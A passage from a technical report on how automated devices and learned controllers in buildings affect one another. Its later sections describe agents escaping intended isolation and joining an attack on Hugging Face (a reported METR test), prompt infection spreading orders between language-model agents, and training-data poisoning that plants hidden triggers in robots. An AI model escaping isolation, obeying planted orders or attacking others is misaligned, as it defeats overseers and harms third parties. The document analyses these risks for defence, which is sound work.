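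Some of the map's advantage came from a poor starting point. When the researchers added three worked examples to the prompt, the text-only version improved to 62 and the version with the map to 79. A balanced set of examples improved the version with the map further. Conflicts through heat, light, airflow or smoke remained the hardest to find. Without examples, the model with the map found 16 of 31. The definition of such a conflict includes any effect one device has on a condition that another rule monitors, however small. A map of this kind would show that both devices in the 24 °C room affect the window, but measurements like IoTSeer's are needed to find out whether they open it.

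Residents also open windows and change settings in ways that no rule predicts. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) used language models to imitate residents in a simulated room with seven devices and outdoor weather records from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, a model received the time, temperature, humidity and state of each device, then chose new settings. A checker tested ten safety and comfort rules every minute. Without a simulated resident, only four rules were broken. With one, violations of every rule became more frequent, and the common ones included leaving the window open when nobody was home.

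Those violations may reflect the models' behaviour more than people's. Li and colleagues used Vicuna and Llama 2, which date from 2023, and did not compare the models' choices with those of real residents. In the prompt, 1 means "on" for most devices but "closed" for the window, which is easy to confuse. One of the sample answers meant to guide the models gives the room temperature as 0 °C and, a few lines later, as 16 °C. The method can still expose combinations that a fixed timetable would never produce, but the violation rates do not estimate how often real households would break the rules.

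### When blocking an action is dangerous

Blocking unwanted actions can also block ones that somebody needs. Ozmen and colleagues give the example of a fire in a house whose owner is out. Software that refuses every command to unlock the door while the house is set to "away" would stop a burglar from using the vacuum to get the door unlocked, but it would also keep the door locked during the fire.

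A narrower block is less risky. The researchers added a condition that disables the motion rules while the vacuum is running. A separate rule that unlocks the door when a detector senses smoke would still work. This kind of change fixed 14 of the 16 violations, and the other two involved temperature. However, an owner who comes home while the vacuum is running has to unlock the patio door by hand.

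Sending an alert instead of blocking the action avoids locking anyone in, but it can cause false alarms. One IoTSafe rule sounds an alarm and messages the owner if a sensor detects motion in an empty house. A robot vacuum would trigger this rule every time it passed the sensor.

Moving the devices further apart fixed all 16 violations and blocked no commands. For the vacuum, a "keep-out zone" on its map has the same effect. Where the owner could do without one of the rules involved, removing it also worked each time. Moving devices apart seems the best of these remedies to try first for a door that people may need in an emergency, because it leaves the door's controls unchanged. But moving a device can create new faults, as happened when the sound sensor was moved closer to the washing machine.

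### From houses to large buildings

A version of the patio door problem could also occur in a hospital or an office block. Suppose a motion sensor inside a secure ward unlocks the door for staff who are leaving. A delivery robot that passes the sensor on its round could unlock the door too.

The results are harder to apply to a large building, because Ozmen and colleagues tested only one house. A person cooking or exercising there made no detectable difference to the sensors, but that may not hold in a corridor full of visitors. A wall between the television and the sound sensor made the distance estimate wrong by more than 50%, and a large building has many more walls. Its ventilation also serves several rooms, so heat from one room may reach a sensor in another. The IoTSeer equations assume that air moves within a single room.

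The 70-apartment building of Marghalani and colleagues exists in software and is larger only in the number of homes. It has about three rules per apartment, and the tool examines each apartment separately, so it would miss any effect that crosses from one apartment to the next. The test measures how well a tool handles many small homes, not how it would handle one large, connected building.

Measurement time is another obstacle. At 30 minutes per device, a building with 1,000 devices would take 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous work, and each device would have to run while the others around it were quiet. A building operator could shorten the job by first listing the sensors that can unlock a door, open a window, stop the ventilation or sound an alarm, and then testing only the machines that can affect those sensors. For a delivery robot, that means driving its full route at its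 normal speed and with a normal load, while somebody watches each motion sensor and door along the way. Machines that share a channel also need to be tested together, at the time of day when the room is closest to the threshold. The operator would have to repeat the relevant tests whenever a sensor moves or the robot gets a new route.

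## How a learned controller changes the devices around it

A learned controller in a building usually affects other devices through their set points.

### From a set point to a faster fan

In supervisory control, the learned controller sets a target for each chiller, pump or fan, and the device works towards it using its own built-in control loop. In a large building, chillers (refrigeration machines) often cool water in a plant room. Pumps send the water to air-handling units on each floor, where fans blow air across the cold pipes and into the rooms.

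Suppose the learned controller raises the chilled-water set point from 6 °C to 8 °C. The chiller's own controller reduces the compressor's output until the water leaves at 8 °C. The fans upstairs now blow air across warmer pipes, so the air reaches the rooms less cold. Room temperatures start to rise, and the fan controllers on several floors respond by running the fans faster, even though the learned controller sent the fans nothing.

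Large cooling plants usually already have a supervisory layer of written rules, which engineers call a sequence of operations. The rules determine when each machine starts and which set points it receives. A learned controller takes over some of those decisions and leaves the control loops below it unchanged. But Savino, Razzano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deploying deep reinforcement learning for low-level HVAC control in multi-zone buildings* that these loops often need retuning once their set points begin to change.

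The alternative is low-level control, in which the program drives valves, dampers and fan speeds itself. Savino and colleagues simulated a teaching building in Turin with four classrooms and a corridor. Their learned controller ran the fan, dampers and coil valve of one central air unit. The boxes that regulate air into each room kept their standard rules from Guideline 36, a set of control sequences published by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. The boxes still reacted to the learned controller because they depended on the air it sent down the shared duct. The simulated system used up to 17% less energy than one that followed Guideline 36 throughout. The real building has five separate rooftop units, so the central unit exists only in the model.

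### What the controller reads, changes and is scored on

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a supervisory controller that DeepMind and Google tested in real buildings with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. Its design comes down to three choices:

- **What it reads.** Every five minutes it received 50 measurements, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. The engineers picked these from 176 available readings, because each day produced only about 300 examples to learn from and irrelevant readings made learning harder.
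- **What it may change.** At one site it had 12 settings. They included the water temperature for each of three chillers, the pressure that drives chilled water round the building, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. (A cooling tower gets rid of the plant's heat outdoors.)
- **What it is scored on.** The score for each five-minute step was minus the energy that the chiller plant used.

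The score covers the plant room but not the fans in the air-handling units, although several of the 12 settings affect how hard those fans must work. The controller also predicted energy use only 15 minutes ahead, so it did not account for effects that took an hour to appear, such as walls warming up.

### A saving in the plant room and a cost on other floors

A learned controller scored only on chiller power can shift energy use to other devices instead of reducing it. In a hypothetical building, such a controller raises the chilled-water temperature. The chillers then have less work to do, but fans on other floors speed up to compensate.

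| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller power | 100 kW | 90 kW | −10 kW |
| Fan power on other floors | 20 kW | 32 kW | +12 kW |
| Total | 120 kW | 122 kW | +2 kW |
| Controller's score for one hour | −100 | −90 | +10 |

The score improves by 10 even though the building uses 2 kW more, so further training makes the controller more likely to repeat the move. The fans' power use rises so much because it grows with roughly the cube of their speed. A speed increase of only 17% takes them from 20 kW to 32 kW, since 1.17³ is about 1.6.

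A comfort limit would not catch this, because the fans make up the difference and the room sensors still read the right temperature. Someone would have to meter the fans to find the loss.

The same change can save power on a milder day. If the fans start at 5 kW, a 17% increase in speed takes them to 8 kW. The building then uses 10 kW less on the chillers and 3 kW more on the fans, a net saving of 7 kW. Banning warmer water altogether would give up that saving, so it is better to include the fans' power in the controller's score. The controller would then lose 2 points an hour by raising the temperature on the hot day and gain 7 on the mild day.

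Two of the published designs include the energy use of some neighbouring devices in the controller's score. The controller of Luo and colleagues often ran the cooling towers harder than the existing rules did. This gave the chillers colder water to reject heat into, which cut their power by more than the towers' power rose. The controller learned to do this because its score included both machines. In the Turin simulation, the room boxes contain electric coils that reheat air when it arrives too cold, so a central controller could reduce the heat pump's energy use by leaving the heating to the boxes. To prevent this, Savino and colleagues subtracted the boxes' electricity use from the winter score.

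Frequent starts and stops wear out a chiller, but the wear is hard to express as energy and does not appear on the day's electricity meter. To limit it, Luo and colleagues did not let chillers switch on or off more than once every two hours.

### When two controllers correct each other

A neighbouring device may have its own controller that counteracts the learned controller's changes. Suppose controllers A and B both affect the air pressure in one duct, and each treats the other's changes as disturbances to cancel. A responds to B's last move with an opposite move k1 times as large, and B responds to A's in the same way, with strength k2. A strength of 0.9 cancels 90% of the other's move. A strength of 1.1 overshoots by 10%, perhaps because an engineer tuned the controller for a duct that responds more slowly.

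Say A makes a first move of size a. B answers with −k2 × a, and A answers that with −k1 × (−k2 × a), which is k1 × k2 × a. Each full round therefore multiplies A's move by k1 × k2, and after n rounds

A's move = (k1 × k2)ⁿ × a

This shrinks towards zero only if the size of k1 × k2 is below 1. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.9 the product is 0.72 and the swings die out, but with 1.2 and 1.1 it is 1.32 and they grow. In the table, A starts by raising the pressure by 10 pascals.

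| Move | k1 = 0.8, k2 = 0.9 | k1 = 1.2, k2 = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| B | −9.0 | −11.0 |
| A | +7.2 | +13.2 |
| B | −6.5 | −14.5 |
| A | +5.2 | +17.4 |
| A, after ten rounds | +0.4 | +161 |

A real fan would reach its top or bottom speed long before the pressure moved by 161 pascals. The swings would then stop growing, and the fan would keep swinging between its speed limits, which wastes power and wears the motor.

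Testing each controller alone would not reveal the problem. When A runs beside a device that never responds, k2 is 0, so the product of the two strengths is 0 and A settles at once, whatever its own strength. A strength above 1 does not always cause instability either, since 1.2 × 0.7 is 0.84. Stability depends on both strengths, and two suppliers who each tune their own controller may never calculate the product.

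The derivation assumes that the controllers take turns, that their strengths stay fixed and that nothing else disturbs the duct. The condition is the same if both move at once. Delays make the conflict worse because a controller may keep correcting a change that the other has already cancelled. Engineers commonly avoid this by making the supervisory layer much slower than the loops beneath it, so that each fan or pump settles before its next set point arrives. In the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, for example, a new water flow took hold within about five minutes, which was also the interval between decisions.

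### Neighbours that keep learning

The strengths in that example stay fixed, but a controller that keeps learning changes its own, so its neighbours face changing conditions. For example, a fan controller may learn, while the chilled water stays at 6 °C, that 60% fan speed holds a full meeting room at 22 °C. If the chiller controller then learns to send water at 8 °C, 60% is no longer enough. The fan controller's data were accurate when it stored them, but they now give the wrong fan speed. If the fan controller relearns, it changes the heat returning to the plant room, and the chiller controller's data go out of date in turn. Researchers call such surroundings non-stationary.

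Luo and colleagues had this problem even though their plant had only one learned controller. Chillers lost efficiency over months as dirt and scale built up, then recovered after cleaning. Temperature sensors drifted and jumped back after recalibration. Engineers changed the software that passed the controller's decisions to the equipment several times during the experiment. The team retrained the controller every day to keep up with these changes.

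One of the controller's best strategies could fail if a neighbouring device changed. Some chillers' sensors read about 1.1 °C higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 7.2 °C. The controller learned to give those chillers a set point of 8.3 °C, which kept the water in the shared pipe at 7.2 °C. If a technician corrected the chiller sensors, the same set point would put the water 1.1 °C over the limit until the controller adjusted.

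More data does not always help. The existing rules at the test sites had produced roughly ten times as many records as the learned controller, but they had nearly always chosen the same settings, so a model trained on those records learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load and ignored the settings. Luo and colleagues got better results by training only on the learned controller's records. A fan controller trained beside a chiller whose settings never varied could likewise learn to ignore those settings.

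A learner can also exploit its neighbour's learning. Jakob Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which either player gains in any single round by betraying the other, but the two do best together by cooperating. Ordinary learning programs, which treated the other player as a fixed part of their surroundings, mostly ended up betraying each other. Programs that also calculated how their own moves would alter the other's next learning step learned to cooperate as long as the other did.

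The same calculation works equally well when a controller is scored only on its own results. A chiller controller scored only on its own plant would gain if the fan controller learned to run fast all the time, and training could favour set points that led to this, even if no engineer intended it. This concern is still theoretical for buildings. Foerster's programs, in their basic form, had access to each other's internal settings, which products from two suppliers would not have. The building experiments described here each had only one learned controller in charge at a time, so they could not have shown one learner shaping another.

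Replacing a learned controller with a fixed timetable of its actions is a simple way to give neighbouring devices stable behaviour to learn from. In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues trained two kinds of controller on a simulated office building, and both scored far better than the building's fixed schedule. They then recorded one controller's actions over a fortnight and averaged them in blocks of up to eight hours to make a timetable. The timetable scored almost as well as the live controller, probably because buildings warm and cool so slowly that rapid adjustments add little.

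The result slightly overstates how well the method works, because each timetable was tested on the same fortnight, with the same weather, that was used to produce it. Even a version with one constant setting for the whole week beat the original schedule, which suggests that the original was poor. Goldfeder and colleagues reported only overall scores, not effects on other devices.

### The DeepMind, Google and Trane experiments

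Luo and colleagues tested their learned controller for about three months at each of two sites, a university plant that cooled several campus buildings and a plant that served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller alternated daily with Trane's existing rules, and the team compared hours with similar weather and load. With the learned controller, the plant used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

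The engineers had tuned the existing rules before the test, so the savings against an average plant might be larger. The controller gained most in cool weather at low load. On hot, busy days the machines ran close to full capacity, so the controller had fewer choices.

The constraints worked in two ways. Fifty-nine limits applied to the settings themselves, such as the allowed range of a chiller's set point. The controller could guarantee these, because it never considered a setting outside them. Another 24 limits applied to readings, such as the temperature in the shared supply pipe, which depend on how the plant responds. For those it relied on prediction, and every five minutes it went through the following steps:

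1. It drew up as many as 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the limits on settings.
2. Ten neural networks, trained separately on the same records, predicted the energy use and the limited readings for each combination.
3. It discarded any combination whose predicted reading, plus a margin for disagreement among the ten networks, broke a limit. If the limit was 7.2 °C and the networks predicted 7.0 °C with a spread of 0.3 °C, the combination was out.
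4. From the rest it usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement. In about 5% of decisions it tried a promising but uncertain combination instead, to gather new data.

The building management system then ran its own safety checks and could alter the settings before they reached the equipment. Separate hand-written rules determined how many chillers ran, because a mistake there would last two hours.

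A learned controller can keep readings within limits only as well as it can predict them. The controller stayed within the limits most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did. Some limits were so tight that both systems broke them, and sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left no valid combination of actions. Facility managers had never needed to write down their requirements so exactly. The engineers loosened several limits after finding that the old rules took useful actions that the learned controller could not.

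Control returned automatically to the existing system if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if it produced no valid action because of a bug or conflicting limits. Staff on either side could also turn the controller off if they disliked its recommendations, and it then stayed off until Trane re-enabled it by hand. The existing rules were the default throughout, so the plant could keep running without the learned controller.

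These experiments did measure effects on some other equipment, because the energy figure covers the whole chiller plant. If the towers had used more extra energy than the chillers saved, the figure would have shown a loss. Luo and colleagues report no energy figures for the fans in the buildings the plant served. The 9% and 13% are therefore savings in the plant, and energy use could have shifted to the fans at either site, as in the illustrative case, without reducing those percentages.

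### A month in an occupied house

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana and compared it with model predictive control. Model predictive control uses an engineer's model of the building to forecast its temperature and plan the heating hour by hour, in this case over the next day. The learned controller used 22% less heating energy than the house's existing thermostat control, and model predictive control used 20% less.

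Much of the learned controller's saving came from keeping the house colder. After the team adjusted for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, its saving over the existing control fell to 7.3%, with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to about 15%. Model predictive control saved 12.7% on the same basis. The two controllers ran in different winters, 2025 and 2023, with 23 usable days each, so the weather may explain part of the gap. The team estimated that the learned controller would need about two days of set-up in a new house, compared with five for model predictive control.

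The house shows how much a supervisory controller depends on the device it works through. Neither method could command the heat pump directly. Each worked out how much power to use, predicted the temperature that would result an hour later, and sent that temperature to the thermostat as a set point. The thermostat had its own sensor in a different place, which often reached the set point early, so the thermostat stopped the heating. The house then used less energy than the learned controller had predicted, and the controller learned from the difference as if the house, rather than the thermostat, had caused it.

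Failed messages caused a similar problem. If a command never reached the thermostat, the records still paired the intended action with whatever the temperature did next. The controller lost about a week to five interruptions caused by external communication or measurement failures. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the set point back from the thermostat before learning from the result.

The data show one effect on another device, the house's electric backup heater, which came on when the set point jumped too far for the heat pump to follow. The learned controller came to treat the backup heater as costly, and raised the morning temperature in two smaller steps that the heat pump could manage alone. On one cold day, the existing control triggered the backup heater three times, while the learned controller used it only briefly, at nine in the morning. The comparison covers heating energy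 and comfort, and does not report effects on the house's other equipment.

### Safe learning against plain rules

Another approach tries to build the comfort limits into the learning itself. A second neural network, called a barrier certificate, learns to separate acceptable conditions from unacceptable ones and steers the controller towards the acceptable side during training. A 2025 experiment applied this to a simulated five-zone office in each season and compared it with a learned controller that had no barrier and with fixed rules. Summer was the hardest test:

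| Controller | Time within comfort limits | Energy per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 89.3% | 3.28 kWh |
| Learned, with barrier | 58.1% | 3.82 kWh |
| Learned, no barrier | 25.0% | 3.45 kWh |

The barrier more than doubled the time within limits, but the fixed rules were more comfortable and cheaper to run. They also used less energy in spring. In autumn, the learned controller with a barrier used about 12% less energy than the rules and met the limits 99.6% of the time.

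The controller may have failed in summer because saving energy in hot weather means letting rooms sit just under the upper temperature limit, where a small error in the barrier puts them over it. Fixed rules leave a margin. The breaches were frequent but mild, with rooms mostly drifting to about 25 °C against a limit of 24 °C. In this comparison the controller adjusted set points only in the building's central zone, but the comfort limits covered all five zones, so the test captured side effects on temperatures in neighbouring rooms. It gave only total energy use, without separate figures for fans or coils.

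### Language models and four levels of autonomy

Evidence on language models is even thinner. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a systematic review, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, cooling and ventilation. They judged none ready for routine use and three close to it. Fifteen of the studies dealt with control, and 12 of those were done only in simulation. The review covers studies indexed up to March 2026 and omits preprints, so newer systems may perform better than those reviewed.

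Neubauer and colleagues sort the studies by who is responsible for the final action, in four levels:

1. The model recommends, and a person decides and acts.
2. The model produces something, such as code or a report, and a person reviews it before anyone uses it.
3. The model issues commands itself where little is at stake, such as comfort set points.
4. The model issues commands with direct safety consequences, such as starting and stopping plant or running emergency ventilation, without human oversight.

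The review found four studies at the third level and none at the fourth. The strongest field evidence came from Office-in-the-Loop, in which a model used images, sensor readings and occupants' comments to choose set points in a real office for about seven and a half weeks. It reported energy savings of 47.9%, and the review classes it as work with people still in the loop. A hospital chiller study presented as a field study actually ran in a simulation, and saved 1.9% compared with an expert's settings.

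Speed is less of an obstacle for supervisory control than for direct control. One chiller design took about two seconds per decision, which is too slow for a fast damper loop but quick enough for set points that change every few minutes. Inconsistent decisions may affect neighbouring devices more than slow decisions do. The review cites a system whose recommendations varied from run to run. A fan controller downstream would have to follow those changes even when the weather and the load stayed the same.

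The review records each study's task, method, evidence, readiness and level of responsibility, but not whether anyone measured effects on other equipment. The four levels of responsibility also leave out these effects, because they grade a command by what it does directly. A comfort set point for one office is treated as low-stakes and placed at the third level. But if the office shares a duct with a laboratory or an isolation room, lowering the set point can draw cold air away from that room, where the stakes are higher.

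## Chains of reactions across many devices

In a cascade, one device's reaction triggers reactions in others. Ozmen and colleagues reproduced a short cascade with real equipment, in which a robot vacuum's movement turned on a heater and the heat turned on a light. How far a cascade goes depends on how many devices can detect each reaction and how likely each is to respond.

### When a chain dies out and when it grows

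A device's listeners are the devices that can receive its messages or sense the heat, motion or sound it produces. R is the average number of further devices that each reacting device triggers. If every device has the same number of listeners, and every listener is equally likely to react,

R = number of listeners × probability that each one reacts

Suppose each device has 20 listeners and each listener reacts with probability 0.03, so R is 0.6. The first device triggers 0.6 others on average. Those trigger 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 more, the next wave is 0.216, and the waves shrink towards zero. When R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first device, is

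1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

which here comes to 2.5 devices.

If a change of settings makes every device twice as sensitive, the probability rises to 0.06 and R to 1.2. The waves now grow from 1.2 devices to 1.44 to 1.73, and the tenth is about 6. The formula no longer applies, because the sum has no upper limit. In a real building the chain ends when too few devices have yet to react. If there are 500 devices, with listeners scattered at random among them, the waves start to shrink once about a sixth of the devices have reacted, and roughly 160 have reacted by the end.

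If the number of listeners falls from 20 to 5 and the probability stays at 0.06, R falls to 0.3 and the expected total to about 1.4. Segmentation reduces the number of listeners by dividing a network so that a device can reach only the parts it needs.

| Listeners | Probability that each reacts | R | Expected total | Chance that nothing else reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 54% |
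| 20 | 0.06 | 1.2 | roughly 160 of 500, if the chain takes off | 29% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 73% |

Individual chains vary a lot around these averages. With R at 0.6, more than half of all chains stop at the first device, but about 3% reach ten devices or more. With R at 1.2, about two chains in three still die out early by chance. An operator who saw three harmless chains in a row could not conclude that R was below 1, because three in a row would occur about 30% of the time even with R at 1.2.

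### Where buildings depart from the formula

The formula assumes that all devices have the same number of listeners, that listeners react independently, that each reaction reaches devices that have not reacted before, and that one trigger is enough to cause a reaction. Real buildings break all of these assumptions, which can make a chain shorter or longer.

Chains are shorter when the same devices respond to many of the others. Twenty devices in one corridor may all respond to one another, so the first wave leaves few new devices to trigger. Loops lengthen chains. If a heater warms a room until a window opens, and the cold air then restarts the heater, the two devices can keep triggering each other all day. Two controllers that keep correcting each other's changes in the same duct also form a loop.

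An average also hides the devices that have far more listeners than the rest, such as the building management system. Suppose that, in the network where R is 0.3, one reaction in ten also triggers a rule in the building management system that changes ten other devices. Each reaction then leads to 0.3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.3 further ones on average, enough for a chain to grow. Measuring only the links between neighbouring devices would still give an R of 0.3.

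Several devices running at once can start a chain that none of them could start alone. In Ozmen and colleagues' house, the three appliances set off the sound sensor only when they ran together, so testing one appliance at a time would have given an R of zero.

Devices that run the same software are unlikely to react independently. If 20 listeners are identical and in similar conditions, they may all react to a message or all ignore it. With a 6% chance that all 20 react and a 94% chance that none do, R is still 1.2, but the chain either stops or jumps from one device to 21. Language models have a similar problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

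Many machines can also react to one outside signal without affecting one another. In their August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe shopping programs that all switch to the cheapest seller. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, and the programs all leave for the next one. Buildings could cause a similar surge in electricity demand. If one supplier's learned controllers ran 50 buildings, and all of them began cooling early to avoid a price rise at three o'clock, an extra 200 kilowatts in each would add 10 megawatts of demand at once.

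Finance has a precedent in the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American shares. Algorithmic trading programs contributed to it, according to investigations that Reid and colleagues cite. Those programs followed rules and did not use language models. Share prices can also move in a fraction of a second, whereas a large building takes hours to warm up, so its operators have more time to step in.

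### When a shared server fails

Devices that never trigger one another can still stop together if they depend on the same server. Suppose 40 devices each fail independently on 1% of days. Five or more will fail on the same day about once in 20,000 days. If they instead fail only when a shared server does, and that server fails on 1% of days, all 40 will stop together about once in 100 days. The average is 0.4 failed devices a day in both cases, so a maintenance report that gives only the average would not show the difference.

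In a robot delivery system, the fleet server and the lift maker's cloud interface both have this position. The library lift that takes its requests through Amazon's cloud messaging service also depends on a third company. If that service failed, the robots could no longer call the lift, though passengers could normally still use the buttons. A failure while the lift was in robot mode could be worse. The buttons do nothing in that mode, so passengers might be unable to use the lift until a time limit in the building's own equipment or a member of staff ended robot mode.

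A server can also become unavailable without breaking. Reid and colleagues give the example of several agents (programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal) that share a fixed daily allowance of requests to an online service. Each agent gains by using the service freely, but together they exhaust the allowance early, and all of them stall, including those that used little. Two robot fleets that shared one account with a lift maker could have the same problem.

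Problems often continue after a server restarts, because every device tries to reconnect at once. In an illustrative case, 400 devices each send a request the moment the server restarts. The server answers 15 requests a second in order of arrival, and a device that has waited 10 seconds abandons its request and sends another. In the first 10 seconds the server answers 150 devices. The other 250 send new requests, but the server first works through their abandoned ones, which are still in the queue. By the time it reaches the new requests, the devices have abandoned those too, so 250 devices stay disconnected while the server runs at full speed.

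If each device had waited a random time of up to a minute before its first request, the server would have received about seven requests a second and could have answered them all promptly. Whether devices wait like this depends on their software, and the devices may come from several makers who never discussed the timing.

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, described a case of this kind in its account of an outage on 7 December 2021. An automatic increase in one service's capacity set off a surge of connections from other programs inside the company's network. The surge overloaded the equipment that joined two parts of the network. Messages slowed down, so programs tried again, which added to the overload. Ring, which makes camera doorbells, and iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum, were among the companies that reported problems.

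Inside Amazon's network, the failure cascaded because each program's retries slowed the others. The doorbells and vacuums failed because they all lost the same service at the same time, and none of them had to trigger another.

### Instructions passed from machine to machine

A lift request in a fixed format contains only a few fields, so a sentence hidden in it would have no effect on the lift controller. But a controller built on a language model receives both reports and orders as text, and it may act on an order from a machine that has no authority to give one. If it also copies the order into its own messages, the order can spread to other devices.

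We can estimate R for messages by multiplying the number of recipients by the probability that each one repeats the order. Suppose each machine writes to ten others. Each recipient has a 0.9 probability of processing the message, a 0.3 probability of then acting on the order, and a 0.5 probability of then repeating it to its own contacts. The product of these probabilities is 0.135, so R is 1.35 and the order can spread widely. If the machines' software stops most of the copying, so that the last probability falls to 0.1, R drops to 0.27. The order still makes an average of 2.7 machines act in the first wave, because stopping the copying doesn't protect the original recipients.

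Security researchers call this "prompt infection", a term Reid and colleagues trace to a 2024 paper by Lee and Tiwari. They consider it a particular risk where agents from different organisations exchange messages. For example, a hospital might run its own building management system while the robot supplier runs the fleet server and the lift maker runs the cloud interface. Each organisation can examine only its own records, so one may notice an odd request and another a strange change of setting without either realising that the two are connected.

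A risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow in posts on Moltbook, a social platform whose users are AI agents. Sixty were copies of one post from the same source. Anyone could also edit existing posts without logging in, so a post that was harmless when checked could later contain an instruction.

These figures count attempts, not how many agents obeyed the instruction or passed it on, and both numbers are needed to calculate R. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which an instruction reaches unrelated organisations within hours. They also consulted companies and, as of mid-2026, had not seen any that deliberately connected agents across different parts of the business, so there are currently fewer paths for such a chain.

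Ordinary mistakes can spread by the same route. In a study that Reid and colleagues cite, Barrak examined a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A false record can last even longer if several machines rely on it. For example, if a robot wrongly marks a corridor as blocked on a shared map, the other robots avoid the corridor and never find it clear, so the mistake stays until a person removes it.

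In at least one large case, messages between software agents, not robots, led to joint action. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a July test, although the company had meant to keep them isolated. METR also reported that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

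### From a message to a physical movement

A false message becomes a physical hazard when it reaches a device with a motor. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that use AI, divides a robot into four layers: its sensors and motors, the operating system and the software that carries messages between its parts, the programs that interpret its surroundings and plan, and the cloud services that supply data and updates. It then follows three faults from one layer to another.

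In the case closest to a building network, an unauthorised program joins the robot's internal messaging system, which does not check who is sending messages. The program sends a false speed command, and the motor controller carries it out, driving the motor beyond its safe range. The command bypasses the planning software, so a safety check there cannot stop it.

Another fault starts in the cloud, when a corrupted example enters the training data. The robot behaves normally with the resulting program until it encounters a particular scene, then makes an unsafe movement. This may happen long after the corruption and far from its source. If a supplier sends the same program to a whole fleet, every robot has the same hidden fault, much as devices that depend on one server share its failures.

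The remaining example begins with a laser pulse aimed at a robot's distance sensor. The robot's software registers an obstacle that does not exist, and the robot brakes hard. Feng and colleagues describe the effect only up to this point, but in a hospital corridor it could continue, because the stationary robot is a real obstacle to any robot behind it. If the corridor is too narrow for robots to pass each other, a false reading in one would hold up all of them, even though each stopped correctly for the obstacle it detected.

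Feng and colleagues point out that a harmlessly worded instruction can lead to a dangerous movement, because checking the text does not test whether the movement is physically safe. For example, "Take the trolley to ward 6 by the shortest route" sounds harmless, but following it may be unsafe for a robot with a heavy load if that route includes a steep ramp.

Feng and colleagues present the three cases as illustrations, not as a complete list of the ways a fault can travel. They reconstruct their worked examples from published experiments rather than from accidents in buildings. Each case ends with the movement of one machine. OECD's *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes how an attack could spread from robot to robot. Security researchers found a flaw in Unitree's walking robots that would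 let an attack copy itself from one robot to the next, though the entry does not record an outbreak. Here R would depend on how many vulnerable robots came within Bluetooth range of an infected one, so an outbreak could not occur within a hotel that had only one robot.

### The Erbai video

A video from a showroom in Shanghai appears to show one robot persuading others to leave. Erbai, a small white robot, rolls up at night to some larger robots parked by a wall and asks one whether it is working overtime. The larger robot says it has no home, and follows when Erbai tells it to come home with him. Erbai then repeats "go home", and more robots join until there are twelve. According to Deccan Herald, a security camera recorded the video on 26 August 2024. SAYS's *You Working Overtime?* dates its release to 9 November, and it drew more than 30 million views on Douyin, the Chinese version of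 TikTok.

The published accounts agree that the event was a test and that a person had ordered Erbai to bring the other robots along, but they disagree about why the larger robots obeyed. Gulf News' *Caught on video* reports that the owner of the larger robots had agreed to the test but had not expected Erbai to gain access to their operating protocol, the internal commands and permissions that control them. Deccan Herald also describes this access and adds that Erbai's maker had not expected the other robots to follow.

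In The Star's *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears* (2024), the developer, Mao Feifei, says he programmed the robots to recognise the hall's exit as "home" and to head there on the command "go home". A colleague, Hai Wei, says the conversation was unrehearsed and came from generative AI. Both statements can be true, since the robots could have produced new sentences on the spot while a fixed command moved them.

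King of Computer Media's *China's AI robot "Er Bai" actually led a great escape* (2024) says the access was part of the two companies' arrangement. If so, Erbai did not break into anything. The surprise in the Gulf News account is hard to reconcile with either version. Gulf News also names Unitree as Erbai's maker, while The Star names the start-up Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology. The Star seems more reliable on how the test worked because it attributes the explanation to named people at the start-up, although the start-up was preparing to sell the robot.

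On that account, the video is weak evidence that one machine can persuade another. If "go home" was a command with a destination already attached, the larger robots responded to it much as a lift responds to a floor call, and the talk about overtime may have made no difference. The company could have tested this by playing "go home" through a loudspeaker with no conversation, then running the conversation again with the command switched off. None of the accounts mentions such a comparison, or more than the one filmed run.

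The video supports the narrower conclusion that a robot from one company, with the right commands and permissions, could move twelve machines that belonged to another. Anyone with those permissions could have done the same from a laptop.

The chain also seems to have stopped after one step. Erbai triggered twelve robots, and no account describes any of them triggering another, so R was 12 for Erbai and apparently zero for the rest. The accounts differ on whether the group got outside. Deccan Herald reports that the robots left the showroom, but King of Computer Media reports that they got no further than the door, which had no network connection and so could not receive a command to open.

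## Authorisation: deciding which machine may command which device

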